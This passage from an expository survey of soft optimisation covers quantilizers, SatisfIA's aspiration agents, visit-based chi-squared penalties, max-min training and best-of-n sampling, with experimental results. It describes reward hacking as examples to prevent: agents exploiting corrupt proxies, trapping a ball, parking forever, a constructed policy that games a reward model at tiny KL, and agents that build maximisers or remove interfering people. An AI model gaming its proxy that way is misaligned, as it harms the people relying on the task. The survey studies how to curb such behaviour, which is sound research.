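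On this definition, an ordinary quantilizer is already stable if the assumed limit on the proxy's error holds. Suppose some policy builds a maximiser that does enormous hidden harm. If the average error under γ is at most k, γ must give that policy a tiny probability, so a quantilizer will rarely choose it. The same reasoning applies to an agent that draws its actions one at a time, each conditional on the earlier ones. The remaining difficulty is justifying the assumption that the average error is at most k.

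Gillen doubts that this assumption holds with a small k for the kinds of γ that designers can easily write down. A simple distribution over policies doesn't clearly separate those that create optimisers from those that don't, so near the top of the ranking most of the probability is on policies that create optimisers. This resembles the brick tower example, in which the harmful route becomes the most likely one once the task is hard enough. In the extreme case, if γ always rewrote itself as a maximiser, the quantilizer would too.

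This objection is strongest when γ is spread over a wide range of possible programs. One reader instead imagined γ as a record of how people act through a particular interface, where "stop being a quantilizer" isn't an option because people aren't quantilizers. Gillen thought a γ this narrow would restrict the agent's abilities too much. Even that γ might include asking someone else to build an AI.

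Gillen's best guess at a remedy is to draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar states and policies. They have to be simple because the agent would learn them from few examples. Crossing a boundary would give the adversary more power, so any plan that led somewhere unfamiliar would have a poor worst case, even if it worked through a newly built agent. An infrafunction is a convenient way to store the boundaries because it can score a new optimiser's actions by their consequences, whereas a base distribution has to assign them the right probability in advance.

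But this remedy has a side effect, which Gillen thinks is unavoidable. An agent that treats unfamiliar worlds as dangerous, no matter who creates them, has an incentive to stop people from creating them. Gillen had earlier suggested penalising policies that gain much more power than a quantilizer normally would. That penalty might also limit this side effect, since stopping people from changing the world probably takes a lot of power.

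### Explicit safety criteria instead of plain randomness

Jobst Heitzig, who works on the SatisfIA project, objects to picking a policy at random from those that do well enough. He thinks this may take too much computation when a task has many steps, and that unsafe ways of reaching the goal may not be rare enough for a random draw to avoid them. He would prefer the agent to check explicitly which of the acceptable policies are safe. His concern about safety assumes that the agent draws uniformly from the good policies, so it has less force against a quantilizer whose γ comes from human behaviour.

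SatisfIA's agents have an aspiration, which is a target for the expected value of some quantity. The agent tries to hit the target exactly, whereas a satisficer with the same target could overshoot it by any amount. When the agent is in a given state, it works as follows:

1. For each action, find the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still reach afterwards.
2. Pick one action that can be expected to reach the target or less, and another that can be expected to reach the target or more.
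3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. After seeing the result, rescale the target to fit what is still possible, and repeat.

SatisfIA proves that this hits the target on average if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable. The agent computes the ranges in step 1 recursively, working backwards from the end of the task, so it never has to search through whole policies.

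In the project's example, an agent goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there in time two times out of three. At the market it buys three apples or six. Suppose its target is an average of 3 apples. Walking can average between 3 and 6, and public transport between 2 and 4, so either can meet the target. If the agent walks, it buys three apples. If it takes public transport and arrives in time, its target rises to 4.5 to make up for the times it doesn't arrive, and it buys three or six with equal probability. Both policies average 3 apples, but walking yields exactly 3 every time, while public transport yields 0, 3 or 6.

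Usually only one or a few policies maximise a quantity, but a great many achieve a given average value of it. An agent aiming for that average can therefore choose among these policies by other criteria. It could prefer policies with less variable results, as in the apple example, or ones that change the environment less or give the agent less power.

Meeting the target doesn't by itself make an agent safe. SatisfIA describes an agent told to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet this target on average by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with carefully chosen probabilities. Safety therefore has to come mostly from the criteria.

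According to *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the algorithm behaves like a quantilizer if you change how it passes its target from one step to the next. This works only when the agent has a single quantity to control.

A reader of the project's work objected that the real danger is conflict between goals, not maximising. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still find that removing people who might interfere is the surest way to get them. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a serious problem and presented aspirations as a possible part of safety, not a complete plan. He argued that an agent should reject a task that would probably interfere with other people's goals, and that a human jury might have to approve each plan made by the most powerful systems.

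Explicit criteria are also subject to Goodhart's law, because a measure of power or side effects is another proxy. *Mild optimization* warns that an agent that minimises its impact will find any flaw in the measure, and recommends combining a low-impact goal with mild optimisation so that the agent doesn't push hard on either the task or the impact measure. An agent could do this by quantilizing among the policies that meet its aspiration and pass its safety checks. SatisfIA's theorem covers the quantity the agent is aiming for but doesn't limit hidden cost, so the agent would still need a trusted γ to protect against harms that nobody thought to measure.

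SatisfIA also assumes that designers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from anything the agent learns. This stops training from turning the algorithm into a maximiser, but the agent could still build a maximiser elsewhere unless the safety criteria count doing so as a gain in power or a large change to the world.

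## Tests in reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence for soft optimisation so far consists of proofs and small worked examples. Researchers have also run experiments in simulated environments, where they know the true reward but train the agent only on a proxy. They can then measure how much true reward each method gains or loses, which designers of real systems usually can't do.

### One corrupt tile

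In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested a quantilizer on a grid of 25 tiles. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stays put. Empty tiles give a reward of 0.1, and one, two or four goal tiles give 0.9. One corrupt tile appears to give 1 but has a true reward of 0.

The test compared three kinds of agent. The Q-learning agent estimates the future reward of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. The softmax agent makes the same estimates but always picks at random, favouring actions with higher estimates. The quantilizing agent wanders until it has visited every tile, then goes to a random tile among those whose observed reward reaches a threshold and stays there. This amounts to quantilizing with a uniform γ over the tiles, where q is the share of tiles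 that reach the threshold.

Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average observed reward per step, then the average true reward.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
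| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.94 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.98 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.77 |

Q-learning gets stuck on the corrupt tile. The softmax agent also spends most of its time there, because it randomises over actions rather than states. Everitt and colleagues give an extreme example where one action leads to a good state and many others all lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomises over the two states ends up there only half the time.

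All three thresholds admit only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. With one, two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent should therefore settle on a goal tile with probability 1/2, 2/3 or 4/5, for an average true reward of about 0.45, 0.60 or 0.72. The results for two and four goal tiles roughly fit this. With one goal tile, the results of 0.13 and 0.05 are far too low to be due to chance, so the agent in those runs probably didn't choose evenly between the two tiles. An agent that stayed on a tile chosen at random from all 25 would average about 0.13.

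Results also vary widely between runs, since a quantilizer that picks the corrupt tile stays there permanently. Quantilization only limits how often this happens.

### Quantilizing human demonstrations

In 2019 Carey tried quantilizing on recordings of people playing three simple games, with the rewards changed so that the proxy was misleading.

| Game | Proxy | True reward | What the maximiser did | Recordings |
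|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the top fraction q of the recordings, ranked by proxy reward. The imitator was trained on all the recordings, and the maximiser was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the proxy. The values of q ranged from 0.5 to 0.01.

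Quantilizing beat maximising in all three games, but it clearly beat imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so the abstract's claim that quantilizing "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong.

These results don't match the theory. Carey's theorems favour quantilizing when there are no hidden benefits, and Video Pinball is the only one of the three games that rules them out. But a smaller q didn't reliably raise the game score there, and selection can't help if it doesn't improve the proxy. Small samples may be part of the reason. The top 1% of recordings is 38 examples in Hopper, but only 9 in Mountain Car and about 4 in Video Pinball. The network also copies the examples imperfectly, so training it on fewer but better ones can make it perform worse.

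### Penalising visits instead of actions

More recent work trains the agent on the proxy with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, rather than drawing from a top fraction. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base the penalty on a definition of a reasonable proxy. As in Kosoy's quantilal control, γ and π here are shares of time, so γ(s, a) is the share that the reference policy spends taking action a in state s. A proxy is reasonable if U and V have a positive correlation, r, over γ. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

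Let u and v be U and V measured in standard deviations above their averages under γ, so that the reference policy scores zero on both. If the agent stays within γ's support, then

E_π[v] ≥ (1/r) × (E_π[u] − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from γ. To prove this, note that u − rv averages zero under γ and has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under π is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound. This is the earlier limit on root-mean-square error, with u − rv in place of the hidden cost.

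The agent therefore maximises

E_π[U] − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under γ. The closer the correlation, the smaller the penalty. An improvement isn't certain, however. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on both U and V, but no policy has a bound above zero.

Most earlier methods penalise the agent for choosing different actions from the reference policy in each state. Such penalties miss small changes that build up over time, as they can when an agent quantilizes each step separately. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, an agent that gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step eventually lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range, into states the reference policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that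 almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

The difference disappears for a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, because its replies don't affect which prompts it sees.

Visits are harder to measure than actions, because no one can directly calculate how often a policy reaches each state. The method trains a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's visits from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of π(s, a)/γ(s, a). Each round of training subtracts a penalty proportional to this ratio from the agent's reward, so the agent loses more reward in situations that the reference policy seldom reaches.

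### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments:

- **Traffic.** The agent drives some of the cars joining a motorway. The true reward is for short journeys, but the proxy is for high average speed. Without a penalty, the agent parks on the slip road forever so that motorway traffic can keep moving fast.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
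- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to the simulated patient. The true reward measures health risk, but the proxy counts the cost of insulin.
- **Tomato.** A robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- **Chatbot.** A small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for Traffic and Glucose.

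| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | Same as actions |
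| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | Same as actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | Not tested |

Maximising the proxy did far worse than the reference policy in every environment. Penalising visits worked better than penalising actions in all four environments where the two differ. In Glucose, penalising actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, while penalising visits cut the health risk by about a third.

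The last row allows a rough estimate of what caution costs. In Traffic and Glucose, the chi-squared penalty on visits achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In Pandemic it achieved only 11%, probably because the proxy gives the agent no reason to reduce political cost. (In Tomato it did better than training on the true reward, so that training can't have found the best policy.)

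These figures probably overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice. Each is for the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward, which designers couldn't do outside an experiment.

### An adversary limited by correlation

Liu and colleagues, whose adversary has to respect the same correlation, calculate the worst case exactly. Any v with correlation r to u under γ has the form

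v = r × u + √(1 − r²) × w,

where w averages zero under γ, has a standard deviation of one and has no correlation with u. The adversary can choose only w. It does the most damage by making w low in the situations that the agent visits more often than the reference policy, after allowing for what the score u already explains. In the worst case,

E_π[v] = r × E_π[u] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E_π[u]²).

The agent maximises the right-hand side. If r is 1, the adversary is powerless and the agent can maximise the proxy within γ's support. As r falls, the agent gets less credit for proxy reward and a larger penalty for departing from γ.

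The right-hand side is also a lower bound on the agent's true improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. This bound depends on the true reward being in the adversary's set and on the agent staying within γ's support.

The new term, E_π[u]², reduces the penalty because some departures from γ are safe. In an example where proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, we can compare three policies. The first has a density ratio relative to γ equal to twice the score, the second draws from the top half of γ, and the third draws from the top fifth.

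| Policy | r = 0.9, exact | r = 0.9, earlier bound | r = 0.5, exact | r = 0.5, earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio twice the score | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Top half | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Top fifth | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.56 | −0.69 |

The adversary can't reduce the first policy's true reward by choosing w, because the policy's density ratio increases linearly with the score and the correlation already determines how much true reward such a policy gains. The quantilizers' density ratios are not linear in the score, which helps only when r is high.

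Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier bound is positive for the same policies as the exact value, so it is just as good for checking whether a policy is certain to beat the reference policy. But it understates the guaranteed margin.

### Worst-case and average returns

Liu and colleagues trained max-min agents in the same five environments, and the next table compares them with agents trained using the chi-squared penalty on visits. True returns are in the environments' own units (thousands for Glucose), and Traffic uses a different scale from the earlier table. Worst-case returns are in standard deviations and leave out situations that the reference policy never reached.

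| Environment | Reference, true | Penalty, true | Max-min, true | Penalty, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min agents had better worst cases in every environment. Their improvement in true return was about a quarter smaller than the penalised agents' in Traffic and Tomato, and about a third smaller in Chatbot. They lost nothing by comparison in Pandemic and Glucose, and in Pandemic the penalised agent did worse than the reference policy.

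But every worst case in the table is below zero, which is the reference policy's score on this scale, so plain imitation has a better worst case than any trained agent. A perfectly trained max-min agent would score at least zero, because it could always copy the reference policy. Training therefore fell well short of the optimum. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for any of these agents, so its bound doesn't explain the real improvements in true return.

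Part of the difficulty comes from the discriminator, which gets only a few updates per round in the original method and so underestimates how unusual some situations are. When Liu and colleagues trained it more thoroughly but kept the chi-squared penalty, the worst case in Glucose improved from −27.5 to −8.8. In Traffic, the time spent in situations that the reference policy never reaches fell from about 0.04% to 0.02%. The max-min agent spent no detectable time in such situations in Traffic, but it spent about 0.001% of its time in them in Tomato, which is enough to void the guarantee there.

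A second version of the method restricts the adversary by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The adversary chooses only the weights, so the guarantee depends on the designers having listed every feature that matters. Agents trained with this version had positive worst cases against this adversary, 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. When the adversary could also use the true reward's features, some of which were missing from the proxy, the worst cases fell to −0.12 in Traffic and −0.17 in Pandemic.

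For Traffic and Pandemic, Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation and averaged each agent's return over them. The max-min agent had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. The reference policy had the lowest average throughout, although it had the best worst case.

### When the correlation is wrong

Designers have to choose r before training, and they rarely know its true value. The table shows worst-case returns in Traffic for agents trained with one r and tested against an adversary with a different r.

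| r used in training | Tested at r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2,795 | −268 | −82 | −22 |
| 0.5 | −77,100 | −19,500 | −6,170 | −1,350 |
| 0.9 | −301,000 | −95,100 | −27,300 | −9,330 |

The results in each row improve from left to right because a higher correlation gives the adversary less freedom. An agent trained for r = 0.3 does about ten times worse if the real correlation is 0.1.

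The agent trained for r = 0.9 should have the best worst case at r = 0.9 (the last column), but its result there is over 400 times worse than that of the agent trained for r = 0.3. The differences between rows therefore reflect both the choice of r and how well the training worked.

Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each environment except Chatbot. The max-min agents earned a higher true return than the reference policy in 13 of the 36 settings. These were 0.3 and 0.4 in Traffic, 0.2 to 0.6 in Tomato, and 0.7 to 0.9 in both Pandemic and Glucose. The chi-squared penalty at matching strengths beat the reference policy in 15 settings, though Liu and colleagues note that those strengths cover a narrow range.

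The paper suggests starting with a moderate r when there is no better way to choose it, since values around 0.3 to 0.4 worked well in Traffic and Tomato. But in Pandemic and Glucose, those values gave much worse results than the reference policy. The paper attributes the poor results at low r to excessive caution, but this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. A very cautious agent should do at least as well as the reference policy, but at r = 0.1 the Tomato agent watered almost nothing and had a true return of 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy.

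A better way to choose r is to measure the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, calculate the correlation and use the lower end of its confidence interval. Another proposal, which Liu and colleagues leave for future work, is to train one policy that is never too far behind the best policy for any possible r.

### Rare disasters

Estimating r from a sample has the same weakness as estimating k. In the stock trader example, profit and true utility are identical except in a crash, so a sample of 10,000 decisions will probably show a correlation of 1. The crash lowers the correlation over the whole base distribution γ to about −0.80. Profit therefore isn't a reasonable proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and neither correlation bound applies. The average error is still only 1, so the guarantee of about 6.7 for the 0.3-quantilizer still holds.

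The experiments don't test for this kind of failure, because they report average returns over a few training runs, which could easily miss a disaster that happens once in 100,000 decisions. Neither Laidlaw and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compare their agents with a quantilizer, so there is no direct evidence on whether a strict cap on the density ratio would have prevented more harm than a chi-squared penalty, or how much more reward the agents would have lost.

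## Soft optimisation in language models

Language model developers routinely use two soft optimisers, though they seldom call them that. In best-of-n sampling, a trained model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the developer changes the model's weights to raise the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In both cases the original model, called the reference model, supplies the base distribution γ, and the reward model's score is the proxy U.

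### Best-of-n and the quantilizer

Best-of-n can return a response only if it has drawn that response at least once. The chance of drawing a given response a in n attempts is at most n × γ(a), so

π(a) ≤ n × γ(a).

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, so the limit on expected hidden cost is also the same, n × k. This limit holds however badly the reward model ranks the responses.

By Taylor's theorem, no strategy under this cap gets a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer, so best-of-n can't beat it. We can measure the gap in percentiles, where a response's percentile u is the share of γ that scores below it. If no two responses tie, best-of-n gives a response a density ratio of n × u^(n−1), which rises from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to n at the top, and its average percentile is n/(n + 1). The quantilizer has a density ratio of n throughout the top 1/n, and its average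 percentile is 1 − 1/(2n). With n = 10, the averages are 0.909 for best-of-n and 0.95 for the quantilizer.

In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely actions, best-of-10 has an expected proxy utility of about 910 and an expected hidden cost of just under 10. The 0.1-quantilizer has the same cost, to within rounding, and a proxy utility of 950.5.

The comparison changes if the designers limit the KL divergence instead. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.40 nats for n = 10. The quantilizer's is log n, or 2.30 nats. Weakening the quantilizer until its average percentile matches best-of-10 gives a fairer comparison:

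| Method | Average percentile | Largest density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 10 | 2.30 | 9.0 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.18 | 0.909 | 5.5 | 1.70 | 4.5 |
| Softmax on the percentile, β = 11 | 0.909 | 11 | 1.40 | 4.5 |

For the same average percentile, the quantilizer has the smallest density ratio and best-of-10 has the smallest chi-squared divergence. Softmax necessarily has the smallest KL divergence, but best-of-10's is within half a percent of that.

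Which distance matters depends on how the proxy goes wrong. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error limit k is 0.02. If k limits the average error, the best choice of n is 6, which guarantees 0.74, while the best quantilizer guarantees 0.80. If k limits the root-mean-square error, the best choice of n is 26, which guarantees 0.890, while the best quantilizer guarantees 0.889 and the best possible policy 0.894. Developers who worry about rare disasters therefore have a reason to prefer the quantilizer. For milder errors, the two methods do almost equally well if developers choose n or q well.

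### True reward rises and then falls

Measuring the harm from over-selection takes a great many human judgements. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's labels on 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold score changed.

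The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the change in the gold score closely followed

d × (A − B × d) for best-of-n,

d × (A − B × log d) for reinforcement learning.

A and B are constants that depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The first formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. It peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at n = 20, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about n = 10,000.

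Larger reward models and more data led to higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size.

Two findings count against relying on KL divergence. Reinforcement learning took a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The KL penalty also didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

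Some later methods train directly on people's preferences and have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In this model, a policy with a KL divergence of D from γ can improve the expected true reward by at most σ√(2D). A policy that learns from N comparisons can improve it by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pN)), where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt.

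A KL divergence much above log(pN) is therefore wasted. Having a hundred times as much data raises log(pN) by only about 4.6 nats. A quantilizer's KL divergence is log(1/q), so the same increase corresponds to dividing q by 100.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that best-of-n reached, for n up to 8,192, grew roughly with the square root of log N, though growth with log N fitted almost as well. But their theory assumes an ideal proxy, one that gives the exact expected reward given the data. Selecting too hard by such a proxy neither helps nor hurts. With real reward models, it can lower the gold score, as Gao's falling curves show.

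### High proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

A KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that almost always copies the reference model but very rarely gives a response with an extremely high proxy score.

Pick a high score t, and let T be the probability under γ of scoring above it. The new policy raises this probability to G/t and otherwise behaves like γ. Since every score in that region is above t, the average proxy score rises by roughly G or more. The KL divergence is about

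(G/t) × log((G/t)/T).

In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/T) grows more slowly than t. As t increases, the KL divergence therefore shrinks towards zero while the gain in proxy score stays at G, which can be as large as we like.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ for t above 1, so that the average under γ is 1.5, and let G be 10. Each policy in this table has an average proxy score of about 16:

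| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it under γ | Chance under the new policy | Density ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 100,000 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 10 million | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 10¹³ | 0.0003 |

If the true value V is not itself heavy-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the reference model must have nearly the same expected V as that model, so the extra proxy score is all error.

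The construction works only because the density ratio in the fourth column can grow without limit, so capping the ratio blocks it. Under a cap of 1/q, scores above t can add at most 1/q times as much to a policy's average as they add to the average under γ. This bound approaches zero as t grows, provided γ has a finite average score. With a cap of 10, the chance of a score above 1,000 is at most 1 in 100 million, and such scores add at most 0.000015 to the average. No policy under this cap can average more than about 3.2, which is the 0.1-quantilizer's average. Best-of-10 also stays within this cap, so it can't reproduce the construction either.

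The remaining gain may still be mostly error, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example, where a quantilizer with a very small q lost most of its gain in true utility.

It is unclear whether real reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two, and the scores that the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings that would get extreme scores from Starling. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02, so the string is useless for this kind of attack. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

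If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of V, harder selection should keep raising V, with or without a KL penalty. But Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors weren't independent of V, so responses the reward model overrated were also worse than average.

Limiting the reward itself would also prevent the failure, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues mention an agent that trades shares, where profits and losses have heavy tails. If the designers clip these to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it passes the limit.

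### When best-of-n falls short

In best-of-n, a larger n makes it more likely that a good response is among the candidates, but it also raises the cap on the density ratio. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can perform worse than it needs to because n controls both.

They assume that the proxy's root-mean-square error under γ is k, and that both true and proxy rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R. They compare each method with a good policy π*, and measure how much of γ's probability π* has to move by

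C = E_γ[(π*/γ)²],

which is 1 plus its chi-squared divergence. Up to constant factors, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most

R × C × L/n + k × √n,

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the risk of not finding a response as good as those of π*. The second is the damage from the proxy's errors, and it follows from the earlier limit on root-mean-square error, because best-of-n has a root-mean-square density ratio of n/√(2n − 1), which is never more than √n.

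The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall proportional to k^(2/3), ignoring the logarithm. For any n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where best-of-n does no better than this. The lowest shortfall that any method can guarantee is proportional to k × √C. So if developers make the reward model a thousand times more accurate, the guaranteed shortfall for best-of-n shrinks only a hundredfold.

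The problem arises when π* relies on responses that are very rare under γ, because n must then be large to find them. If π* never has a large density ratio, a moderate n is enough to match it and the problem disappears.

The repair is to maximise

E_π[U] − (λ/2) × χ²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy is the p = 2 policy from the game with a limit on root-mean-square error. Its density ratio is max(U(a) − b, 0)/λ, where b is the threshold. Huang and colleagues draw from it as follows:

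1. Draw n responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the b for which max(U − b, 0)/λ averages 1 over the sample.
3. Go through the responses in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(U − b, 0), and return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the reference model.

Here λ controls how far the agent departs from γ, and n affects only how accurately it follows the policy, so more computing never weakens the guarantee. About R/λ draws are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Doing the same for softmax could take around exp(βR) draws, because its density ratio can be exponentially large.

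The experiments show a smaller benefit than the theory. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 with the weakest reward model lowered the language model Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by a relative 5.6% compared with no selection, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. The chi-squared method did better in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. Huang and colleagues used the best λ for each combination but kept n at 8,192, so the results don't show that the method beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They suspect the gap is small because each answer was either right or wrong, a case where tuned best-of-n is close to optimal under their theory.

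### The quantilizer rediscovered

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-n by measuring success by win rate. Developers often use this measure, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's response to another model's. Sriraman and Block assume that the reward model disagrees with the true preferences on only a small share of pairs drawn from γ. Under this assumption, they prove that best-of-n with the right n achieves the best possible win rate up to a logarithmic factor, and that the chi-squared method can do far worse.

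But too large an n still does harm, so they look for a policy that doesn't deteriorate as n grows. Their objective charges the agent only for density ratios above a cap M:

E_π[U] − R × E_γ[max(π/γ − M, 0)].

Moving one unit of probability to a better response gains at most R, and moving it above the cap loses R, so the agent cannot gain by exceeding the cap. By Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, the best policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Sriraman and Block derive the same rule without citing any work on quantilizers.

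They approximate it in the way described earlier, by drawing N responses and returning a random one from the best N/M. When N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-10 is thus the cheapest version of a 0.1-quantilizer, and developers can see what more computing would buy them:

| Responses drawn | Chosen at random from | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The best 1 | 0.909 |
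| 20 | The best 2 | 0.929 |
| 100 | The best 10 | 0.946 |
| 1,000 | The best 100 | 0.950 |

All four keep the density ratio at or below 10. Most of the benefit comes with the first hundred draws.

The optimality result for best-of-n has little bearing on rare disasters, because a catastrophic response lowers the win rate no more than any other lost comparison. If the stock trader set off a crash once in 1,000 decisions, its win rate would drop by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the average loss would be about 99,000 dollars per decision. The quantilizer's cap still limits the expected cost in that case, but that limit doesn't depend on the win rate.

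### Changing weights, selecting outputs and changing prompts

Developers can also pursue a score by rewriting the instructions a model receives. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic prompt optimiser that raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The system was no more precise at finding defects, which was the task.

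Wahi argues that no method is always the most dangerous, not even changing the weights, which can produce the widest range of behaviour. If one method can produce every policy that another can, its worst possible policy is at least as bad, but a real search may never find that policy. Distance from the reference model isn't a reliable measure of danger either, because a small shift towards an overrated response can do more harm than a large shift elsewhere.

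Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies:

| Output | Share of γ | True utility V | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
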